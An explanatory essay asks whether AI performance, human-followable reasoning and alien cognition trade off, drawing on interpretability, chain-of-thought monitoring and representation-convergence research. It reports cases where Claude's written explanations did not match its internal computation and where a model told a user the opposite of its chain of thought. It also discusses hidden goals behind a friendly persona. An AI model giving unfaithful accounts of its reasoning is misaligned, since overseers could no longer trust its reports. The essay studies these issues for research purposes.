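# High performance, human-followable reasoning and alien cognition in AI: do they trade off?

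## Three properties and how they come apart

An AI system's performance is how well it does a task, judged by results alone. Its reasoning is legible if it is written so that a competent person can follow each step. Its cognition is alien if its concepts, procedures or patterns of error differ from those of people. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, and researchers disagree about whether more of one has to mean less of another as systems improve.

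The disagreement matters in practice because people often judge what an AI system is doing by reading its written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed": training repeats a simple optimization step many times with an enormous amount of computing power, and nobody can fully describe the resulting system. Pachocki writes that much of the ability of OpenAI's models comes from reasoning in words, but that the company also sees its models becoming much smarter "even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

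### What a language model computes and what it writes

Almost every system in this debate is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple nodes that pass numbers to one another along weighted links. According to the philosopher Cameron Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), "deep" networks have anywhere from five layers to hundreds. Training sets the weights. The numbers that the nodes then compute for a particular input are the network's activations, and no programmer decides what they stand for. At any one point in the network, the activations form a list, or vector, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ), where *m* is in the thousands for a large model.

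A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 300 words takes at least 300 runs. Because each run passes through a fixed number of layers, an ordinary model can work on a problem for longer only by writing more words, which later runs take as input.

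Developers first train the network to predict how existing documents continue, a phase called pre-training. This prediction demands considerable ability. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication, according to three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). In a later phase, post-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model replies to users as a helpful assistant would.

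A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions, which makes chains of thought that ended in correct answers more likely and tends to make them longer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model wrote hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, for a mathematics problem. This kind of training rewards correct answers but gives no credit for text that accurately describes the activations behind it.

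Researchers study these systems in two ways. Evaluation researchers set tasks and grade the model's output, including its chain of thought. Interpretability researchers examine the network's internals for "features", patterns of activation that correspond to something such as a place or a grammatical form, and for the "circuits" that link features together. Their strongest test of an explanation is to change a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares the company's methods to a microscope, but acknowledges that at the time they captured only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, and that analyzing a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work.

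### What it means to follow a model's reasoning

"People can follow how the model got there" may mean that they can read and understand the steps, that they can check the result, or that the steps they read are the ones that produced the answer. The sum 36 + 59 illustrates how these differ.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds such numbers when it answers directly. One path through the network computes the approximate total, another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That reasoning is legible, since a child could follow it, and anyone with a calculator can check the result. However, the reasoning is not faithful, because it doesn't describe what the network did.

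If the model writes only "95", the result is as checkable as before, but there are no steps to read. It could instead print the activations along both paths, thousands of numbers to many decimal places, which would be faithful but impossible for a reader to follow. An example of an uncheckable result requires a different question. If a model projects a city's population in 2080, a reader may understand every line of the projection, and those lines may be the ones that really produced the figure, but nobody alive can establish whether the figure is right. Conversely, a program can check a proof and certify a theorem that no mathematician has yet understood.

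The steps a model writes while solving a problem can be unfaithful, as can the explanations it gives afterwards. Anthropic looked inside Claude as it worked on two kinds of problem, and its written solutions to both would look fine to a reader. When a solution needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64. But when the task called for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation of which they could find no trace.

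Researchers define legibility in different ways. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists three definitions from earlier work: how well a weak verifier can invalidate a misaligned response, whether an AI judge estimates that a human can read and follow the text, and whether human readers find the text interpretable. The first is closer to checking a result than to following an argument, and a model could do well on it and badly on the others.

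The AI-judge approach has the most explicit rubric. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility runs from gibberish (0) to text that is easy to follow and in the user's own language (4). Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Text can get full marks for legibility even if its argument is confused and full of wrong turns, or for coverage even if it is in a language the user cannot read. The researchers do not claim to measure faithfulness, since they think nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it.

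There is a partial way round this. Du and colleagues ask how much a written step changes where the model ends up. Let *V*(*s*) be the probability that the model, continuing from the text *s*, reaches its original final answer, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the same probability once the step *a* has been added. The importance of the step is its advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers let the model finish the problem about 50 times from each point in the text. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences questioning whether it had made an error. The first left the probability unchanged, while the other led the model to find a wrong sign in the placement of a single point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges that saw only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline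 did, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the estimates allows. So a reader can understand every sentence of a chain of thought and still not know which ones affected the answer. A step's advantage shows that adding the step affected the answer, but the step might have done so for reasons other than what its words mean.

### Kinds of alienness

"Alien" is used even more loosely than "legible". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) find that writers apply it to superhuman capability, unintended goals, and ideas that people were unlikely to think of but understand at once when they hear them. For the question of trade-offs, it helps to distinguish five things that could be unfamiliar.

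Reasoning can be alien in its medium. A network computes in vectors, whereas people explain themselves in words. Latent reasoning, which means multi-step reasoning carried out in activations instead of written text, is alien in this sense by definition, but its content can still be familiar. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin, which are the same steps a person would take. When researchers at Anthropic swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output became Sacramento. People are not transparent to themselves either. Buckner argues that human decision-making is also opaque, and that critics who dismiss networks as alien black boxes overlook this.

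An alien procedure can use ordinary concepts and need not be incomprehensible. The two-path addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses only the concepts of rough size and last digit, and it is easy to describe in English once someone has found it. Small networks trained on modular (clock-face) addition have learned stranger methods.

Alien concepts would be harder to deal with. Pierucci and colleagues write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the remainder, *X* = *M* \ *H*, the xeno-semantic space. Their formal argument that *X* might have members is based on the number of possible distinctions. A network with *N* possible internal states admits 2^*N* ways of dividing those states in two. Even ten on-off nodes have 1,024 states and so 2^1024 possible distinctions, a 309-digit number, and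 no science could describe more than a tiny fraction of them. However, nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary and correspond to nothing the network does. The argument shows that alien concepts are possible, but not that any trained model has them, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is still an open empirical question.

They also explain why the evidence so far is less conclusive than it seems. Interpretability research keeps finding familiar things such as sentiment, location and refusal, but most methods begin with a human label and search for a matching pattern. They propose first looking for patterns that appear reliably and that change the output when researchers alter them, and only then asking whether anyone can say what the patterns mean. A pattern that passed those tests, but for which nobody could find a stable description, would be a candidate for alien cognition.

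A system's profile of strengths and errors can also seem alien. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, wrote in its chain of thought that this was correct, told the user that it was incorrect, then apologized and reversed itself. Image classifiers can misclassify a picture after changes too slight for people to see; GoogLeNet, a classifier from Google, labelled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon. Pachocki argues that this kind of unevenness means machine intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence, and that a system becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough respects, whatever it still cannot do. Buckner warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against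 an inflated picture of human competence, so judging whether an error is alien requires comparing it with errors that people actually make.

The last candidate, unfamiliar goals behind a human-like manner, is the least settled. Marks and colleagues argue that models mostly lack such goals. According to their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires a model of whoever wrote it or appears in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, so users deal with something like a person in a story. As evidence, they cite features inside the networks that become active when humans in the training text are secretive or sycophantic. When researchers inject these features, the Assistant becomes secretive or sycophantic too. On this view, the Assistant's intentions remain human-like, and its odd mistakes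 are failures of execution, like those of an author who is bad at chemistry writing a chemist.

In the rival view, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. It has its own aims, possibly inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the opposite extreme, the network is like a neutral operating system on which the Assistant runs. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism learned in post-training that switches between characters to serve a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

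Existing observations fit none of these perfectly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as a fragment of a computer file, which a raw text predictor might do but an agent with a plan would not be expected to. By contrast, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability exercise and a request to help poison a city's water. The model put 88% on the toss that led to the exercise and 1% on the other. Across 50 variants, the pre-trained version of the same network mostly stayed near even odds, so post-training had changed what the network predicts even outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues do not consider such results decisive, and they expect that much larger post-training could make the persona account less complete.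 They are also unsure what the account implies for legibility. The chain of thought should stay readable if the model handles it as the Assistant's own speech, but their account gives no assurance of this if the text is only a step in the computation.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives a stricter definition for written reasoning, one that does not consider goals. A chain of thought contains alien reasoning if it uses normal language, without needless new notation or hidden messages, but human experts still cannot follow the concepts or the argument. The parts they cannot follow must also help performance. If the model does just as well with those parts deleted, the text is merely obscure. The definition also excludes puzzling computation inside a single run of the network, such as the two-path addition.

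The deletion test makes the definition usable. It also ties alien reasoning to performance by definition, since a case qualifies only if the strange parts contributed to the model's performance. But this shows only that this particular model relies on them. Another model might get the same results by steps that experts can follow.

### Combinations and trade-offs

If we treat each property as either present or absent, there are eight combinations, and seven have a reasonably clear example. Each example is a system on a particular task. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro each appear twice because the same network can work in a familiar way on one task and a strange way on another. "Legible" here describes only the written text, whether or not it is faithful.

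| Performs well | Legible reasoning | Alien cognition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No, as far as the text shows | Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard science and mathematics questions that it answered correctly; Emmons and colleagues scored its reasoning 99.8% legible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 by two parallel paths and explaining it as carrying the 1 |
| Yes | No | No | Claude 3.5 Haiku going from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing any steps |
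| Yes | No | Yes | AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess and Go without human games |
| No | Yes | No | Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon, when its text expresses panic and its decisions get worse, as Marks and colleagues describe |
| No | Yes | Yes | Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicting itself over 3 + 5 = 8 |
| No | No | Yes | GoogLeNet labelling an imperceptibly altered panda a gibbon |
| No | No | No | No clear example |

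A full table of this kind shows that the properties are distinct, but they could still trade off against each other. A trade-off limits how much of two properties a system can have at once, and yes-or-no entries don't record degrees.

To state the idea properly, fix a budget and a state of knowledge, and consider every system that somebody could build within them. Give each a performance *p* and a legibility *l*. The frontier consists of the systems that no other attainable system matches on both scores while beating them on one. There is a trade-off at a point on the frontier if *p* can rise from there only when *l* falls. The legibility cost of demanding at least a level *L* is then the performance one gives up:

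*C*(*L*) = max *p* − max {*p* : *l* ≥ *L*}

If *C*(*L*) is zero, requiring legibility *L* does not lower the best achievable performance. A system below the frontier can improve in both performance and legibility, whatever the frontier's shape. The same method applies to alien cognition if we replace legibility with how familiar the system's thinking is to people.

A correlation describes only the systems that exist, and it can be positive even when every developer faces a trade-off. Suppose a poor laboratory can build a model with 60% accuracy and a legibility score of 70, or one with 70% accuracy and a score of 60. A rich laboratory can build one with 80% accuracy and a score of 95, or one with 90% accuracy and a score of 85. Each laboratory loses a point of legibility for every percentage point of accuracy it gains. Yet anyone who surveyed all four models would find that accuracy and legibility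 rise together, because the rich laboratory can spend more on both.

It is just as easy to infer a trade-off from too little evidence. In one experiment, training only for correct answers made a model's reasoning 2.1 points less legible, while training only for faithfulness made it 1.5 points more legible (*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, 2026). The drop may mean that improving accuracy requires some loss of legibility, but it may equally have occurred because the training didn't reward legibility. A single system that matches the best performer and has more legible reasoning would refute a claimed trade-off at that level of performance. Establishing a trade-off requires either a proof that no such system is possible or a long record of serious, failed attempts to build one.

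## Theoretical arguments for and against a trade-off

There are several theoretical arguments that better performance must make a system's reasoning harder for people to follow, or that stronger systems must think in less familiar ways. The oldest concern interpretable models, which a person can follow directly from input to prediction, such as a short list of rules or a formula with few terms.

### The constraint argument

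Let *F*₂ be the set of all models that a developer might consider, and let *F*₁ contain only those that people can follow, so that *F*₁ ⊂ *F*₂. Let *L*(*f*) be the average error of a model *f* over all the cases it could meet. Then

min {*L*(*f*) : *f* ∈ *F*₁} ≥ min {*L*(*f*) : *f* ∈ *F*₂}

because every model that competes on the left also competes on the right. The gap between the two sides is the legibility cost *C*, expressed as error, and it cannot be negative.

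The argument is valid but proves very little. The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so if people can follow at least one of the best models in *F*₂, requiring followable models doesn't reduce the best achievable performance. The same inequality holds for models whose files are an even number of bytes long, and nobody expects that restriction to reduce performance.

The argument also compares the best model in each class, which developers rarely find. They choose the model with the lowest error on a limited set of training examples, and a larger class gives them more chances to pick one that fits chance patterns in those examples. Suppose the best model in *F*₂ errs on 8% of new cases and the best in *F*₁ on 9%. If limited data lead the developer to a model in *F*₂ that errs on 11%, but to one in *F*₁ that errs on 9.5%, then insisting on an interpretable model lowers the error rate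 by 1.5 percentage points, even though the best model in *F*₁ is one point worse than the best in *F*₂.

### Breiman's conflict and the Rashomon set

Whether the loss in performance is usually zero or usually large is therefore an empirical question. The statistician Leo Breiman thought it was usually large. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, contrasted colleagues who start from a simple model of how the data arose with a newer community, mostly computer scientists, who use whatever algorithm predicts best. Among the lessons of the newer work, Breiman listed "Occam: the conflict between simplicity and accuracy". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin summarizes this as the claim that algorithmic models must be complex to be accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this is not true in general.

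Rudin's reply starts from another of Breiman's lessons, that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this lesson after *Rashomon*, a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. He used it against the traditional statisticians, since nobody can tell from the fit alone which model generated the data. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some may also be simple, in which case accuracy and simplicity don't conflict.

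Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Write *L̂*(*f*) for the error of *f* on the training examples and *f̂* for the model in *F* with the lowest such error. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

*R*(*F*, θ) = {*f* ∈ *F* : *L̂*(*f*) ≤ *L̂*(*f̂*) + θ}

If the best model has an error of 10.0% on the examples and θ is half a percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 10.5%. A decision tree with four questions and an error of 10.3% would belong to the set, and choosing it over the best model would add 0.3 percentage points to the error on those examples.

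The larger the set, the better the chance of finding such a tree. Suppose that *F*₂ has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good enough, and that *F*₁ is a random sample of 526 of them. The chance that none of the 526 is good enough is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent, so *F*₁ almost certainly contains a good model even though it is about 190 times smaller than *F*₂. A sample of 104 would give about the same chance if 5% of the models were good enough, but it would take 5,156 if only 0.1% were.

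But nobody obtains interpretable models by random draw, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. The models that people can follow might all lie in a part of *F*₂ that contains no good models. Their more general theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions: similar models have similar errors, and every good complex model has a simple one within some small distance. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. But the conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, because a simple model with nearly the same error as a good model is already a good simple model. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most such conditions are hard to verify in practice.

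Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. On 52 public data sets, they let decision trees grow deeper or polynomials have more terms, and recorded the error of the best model at each stage. In every case the error fell at first, while the share of good models in the class grew or stayed about the same. Then the share began to shrink, and extra complexity barely reduced the error. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds a rule of thumb from this line of research. If several unrelated methods perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

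The same rule gives much less reason to expect that a readable model could match a large language model. Decision trees and regressions don't come close to large neural networks at writing software or holding a conversation, which is the opposite of the pattern that signals a large Rashomon set. A readable model that performs as well may still exist, but it could be hard to find. Finding the best sparse model of a given form can be NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. If developers can't find a legible system with realistic resources, its existence doesn't reduce the performance they have to give up for legibility.

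### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University argues that the trade-off is unavoidable, not just common as Breiman claimed. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues by contradiction. If people could fully explain a large language model (LLM), some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge as if-then rules. But experience has shown, Cheng argues, that expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs, so no such set of rules can cover everything an LLM does. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

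The argument's weak point is its appeal to experience. Forty years of history show that the rule sets people wrote were weaker than LLMs, but the contradiction requires every possible rule set to be weaker, including one that somebody might one day derive from a trained network. Nobody has tested a rule set of that kind, so the failures of the 1980s don't show whether it would be weaker too.

In one sense, a rule set that matches the LLM already exists. A network on a computer is a finite list of multiplications, additions and comparisons on numbers of limited precision, and a person could write out each operation as a rule. The resulting list would be an expert system exactly as capable as the LLM, and it would be human-readable in the sense that a person can read any given rule. It would not be human-readable if that means a person can understand the whole list, but then Cheng needs a reason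 to think that no shorter description is possible.

Cheng argues from the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who cannot put his skill into words. The best angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the gap depends on how deep the blade has gone, and the depth depends on the earlier force and angle. Cheng first grants that a sufficiently thick manual could describe all this "in theory", though not in practice. A few pages later, Cheng claims that it is impossible in principle, because separate rules cannot capture variables that continuously determine one another. But variables that depend on one another can still have a short description. Each planet's path depends on the positions of all the others at every moment, for example, yet the law of gravity that governs them fits on one line.

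Cheng also argues that no model could do the explaining for us, because Gödel's incompleteteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself, and a larger model would itself need explaining. However, Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about arithmetic. It doesn't stop a program from printing its own complete code, which is a well-known programming exercise. A reader can also test an explanation without understanding the model that wrote it, by using the explanation to predict what the explained model will do on new inputs and checking the results.

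Cheng cites a more careful result, a 2025 theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. This limits only short explanations, and the inputs where they fail may be unimportant. A long explanation could be accurate and still readable in each of its parts.

The remaining part of Cheng's argument is the historical record, which is good evidence about one way of building AI. Specialists know more than they can say, so systems built from what they said performed badly, and with that method legibility greatly reduced performance. Another method is to train a network first and describe it afterwards. The two-path addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small success for this method, since nobody wrote that procedure into the model but it can be explained in two sentences. Cheng also argues that information is lost when a model turns its activations into words,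 while an opposing argument is that a fixed number of layers forces a model to write out long reasoning. Experiments on latent reasoning are a better way to judge both points.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, was much more hopeful about long explanations when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah thought researchers might translate a neural network into code that people could understand, although the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. His colleague Gabriel Goh added that the translation should be able to replace the original network without any loss of accuracy. If anyone achieved that, there would be no trade-off between legibility and accuracy for that network.

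In talks, Olah used a graph that plots the interpretability of models against their strength. In his account, the simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts their task requires and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and interpretability falls again.

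On this picture, whether performance and interpretability trade off depends on how capable the model is. They rise together between the valley and human level, but past human level a developer gains one at the expense of the other. Two surveys of different generations of models could therefore report opposite correlations and both be right. Models in the final decline may still be possible to understand. Asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, Olah guessed that it had abstractions human players lack, and described the downward slope as the region where useful abstractions take more and more effort to understand. Hubinger thought the decline might only reflect the limits of unaided human readers, and that people with AI assistance might not see it.

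Commenting on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah wrote that people "shouldn't take this graph too seriously" and that he had made it around 2017 to convey a vague intuition. He based it on informal impressions of image classifiers. He found a classifier of handwritten digits easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Larger networks for small images were perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet was noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 was clearer still.

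Olah also listed other explanations for the pattern. Networks trained on easy data may memorize particular cases, which makes their features hard to interpret however strong the model is. Or the weaker networks may make more use of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In either case, better data or a different design could remove the valley without changing performance. The pattern might also be specific to vision models. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists in language models, because the smallest ones, with one layer, turned out to be easier to interpret than large ones.

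One commenter suggested reconciling the two by having the vertical axis show the amount of capability that researchers can explain, rather than the fraction. A tiny language model may be almost fully understood but do very little, so the curve might then rise for language too. The choice of measure matters for any claimed trade-off, because people can understand more of a stronger model's abilities in total but a smaller share of them.

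A deeper objection concerns the graph's horizontal axis. Because the axis is a single line, it implies that a model moving from subhuman to superhuman ability must pass through human concepts. But if abstractions differ from one another in many independent ways, a model could match human performance using concepts quite unlike people's, and never have familiar ones at any stage.

The errors that networks make could help to show whether concepts differ only in being better or worse. If so, a network with weak concepts should make mistakes like those of a small child, whose concepts are also weak. If its mistakes differ in kind from a child's, without being uniformly worse or better, concepts must vary in more than one way.

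Even if a network used familiar concepts, people might not be able to identify them by inspecting it. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post a year later, pointed out that human concepts are by definition easy for humans to understand, yet neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering them from the wiring of a brain.

### Does the world dictate concepts?

There may, however, be only one good way to reason about a problem. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, basic features of the world lead almost any kind of mind to the same concepts. For example, trees form a cluster of similar things whether or not anyone names them, and an alien studying the Earth would presumably notice the cluster.

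*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons an AI might not share our concepts. There may be many ways to divide up reality, with ours determined by human needs and brains. More useful abstractions than ours may exist. The true structure of the world may also be strange, so that more accurate models of it become stranger too. The essay also notes that the need to limit computation pushes in the opposite direction. One can predict the flight of a cannonball from quantum mechanics, but classical mechanics takes far less computation.

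These considerations apply more strongly to some kinds of concept than to others. The features people use to recognize dogs and chairs may already be close to the best available, and according to the essay, even advanced systems would probably keep using them. In fundamental physics and mathematics, people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts since ancient Greece, and a system that surpassed them would probably do the same. Concepts made for a purpose, like the pawn in chess, depend on what the system is doing, so a system with new activities would invent new concepts. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right about trees, better performance at theoretical physics could still mean less familiar thinking.

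Researchers have tested a related idea by comparing networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and training recovers something about the reality behind them.

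The researchers compared networks by which inputs each one represents as similar. A network turns an input *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), and the similarity of two inputs is the inner product ⟨*f*(*x*ₐ), *f*(*x*ᵦ)⟩. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks also matched each other more closely.

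Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why differences between capable models would shrink as performance improves. First, the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Second, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. Third, training tends to find simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

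They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Suppose that a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Under mild assumptions, the best possible solution satisfies

⟨*f*(*x*ₐ), *f*(*x*ᵦ)⟩ = log [*P*(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ) / (*P*(*x*ₐ) *P*(*x*ᵦ))] + *c*

where *P*(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ) is the probability that the two occur together and *c* is a constant. If thunder and lightning coincide four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4 plus the constant. This holds for a network that sees pictures and for one that reads captions, because the probabilities belong to the events.

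Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. When they used longer captions, agreement rose, as the theory predicts. But the equation determines only the similarities between vectors. Rotating all of a network's vectors together changes the individual numbers but leaves every inner product the same, so two networks could satisfy the equation perfectly and still carry out different computations.

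The measured agreement was also low. The best scores reached about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so on average fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours coincided. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference. They also limit the argument to systems that must do many things well. A special-purpose system may find shortcuts, or representations "detached from reality", that are more efficient for its one task. In such a system, pressure for performance could favour alien cognition.

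### The Aristotelian reanalysis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Several common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in the vectors, even when two networks have nothing in common, and larger networks have vectors with more dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks therefore have more chances to match by luck, since two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

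To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. They then rescaled the observed score *s*:

*s*_cal = max {(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0}

A raw score of 0.40 shrinks to 0.14 if shuffled data often reach 0.30, and to zero if they often reach 0.40.

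Centered kernel alignment compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered its correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on one overall geometry. They say that this refines Huh and colleagues' hypothesis rather than refuting it, because agreement on the whole geometry would imply agreement on neighbours, but not vice versa.

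*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) soon challenged that conclusion's restriction to local agreement. Counting shared neighbours depends only on which items go together, while the global measures also depend on how far apart they are. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that does not compare distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into a single tree using the shortest connections available, then counts how many links two networks' trees share. After the same correction, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size.

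The team then required the distances to match as well. Under a moderately strict requirement, 39% of the neighbour agreement and 35% of the tree agreement remained, and under a stricter one only about 6% of each. A harder test is bound to lower agreement somewhat, but the stricter tests also weakened the tendency for larger models to agree more. On this evidence, capable models increasingly agree on which things are related, both near and far, but agree much less on how closely they are related. Their concepts could therefore still differ. For example, two networks can both place wolves next to dogs but draw the line between them in different places.

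Researchers also disagree about what these results mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may reflect chance correlations, which grow in number as the space of possible correlations grows. It also warns that matching statistics do not establish that two models represent the same thing.

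### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Even if models converged completely, it wouldn't follow that they think as people do. Two networks could choose the same ten nearest neighbours for every picture while people choose ten different ones. The networks might have learned from the same internet text, with similar designs and the same objective, which would explain their agreement without any reference to human minds. Pierucci and colleagues argue that two independently trained systems could converge on the same internal distinction while people have no adequate description of it.

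If models are converging on a representation of reality, how familiar that representation is to us depends on how closely reality's structure matches human concepts. For colours, the match seems close. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that networks trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and they obtained roughly the same arrangement from data on which colours appear together in photographs. But in a domain whose true structure is far from everyday concepts, the same convergence would lead capable models to share representations that are unfamiliar to us. The Platonic hypothesis is therefore compatible with a trade-off between performance and familiarity, and might even predict one in theoretical physics.

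Models might also resemble people because researchers want them to. Huh and colleagues observe that developers often aim, openly or not, to imitate human reasoning, and that this could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Settling whether models resemble people requires measurements on people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore treats agreement with the brain as a separate prediction. If brains share the ideal representation, the factors that bring models closer to one another should also bring them closer to brain activity.

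### What counting distinctions can prove

The most general argument for alien concepts relies on counting rather than on comparisons of this kind. Pierucci and colleagues use it to argue that some of the distinctions a model uses (*M*) may not be among those that people can relate to their own concepts (*H*), which would leave a non-empty remainder, *X*.

Let *Z* be the set of possible internal states of a network. Each distinction between states, such as whether the model is representing Paris, corresponds to a subset of *Z*, so the possible distinctions form the power set *P*(*Z*). Every sentence, formula or program is a finite string of symbols. All finite strings can be put in one infinite numbered list, so the distinctions they describe can be listed too. But if *Z* is infinite, as it is when activations can take any value, Cantor's theorem shows that no such list can include every member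 of *P*(*Z*). Some distinctions therefore have no finite description.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes *Z* finite. Each distinction can then be described in principle by listing the states it includes, but almost all distinctions have no description short enough for a person to read. For example, a network of 30 on-off nodes has about a billion states and hence about 10 to the power of 323 million possible distinctions. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10 to the power of 2 million texts of up to a million characters, so almost none of the distinctions can be described in a text of that length.

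This conclusion is correct, but it holds equally for a panel of 30 light switches, because the count depends on the number of states and not on training. The panel has no alien concepts, since nothing in it uses the distinctions being counted. A trained network uses some of them, but those in *M* are a tiny and far from random selection from *P*(*Z*). Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and post-training then adjusts them according to human instructions and preferences, so Pierucci and colleagues expect *M* to overlap heavily with human concepts. *M* could lie entirely within *H* however large *P*(*Z*) is, which is why they leave the question to research on trained models.

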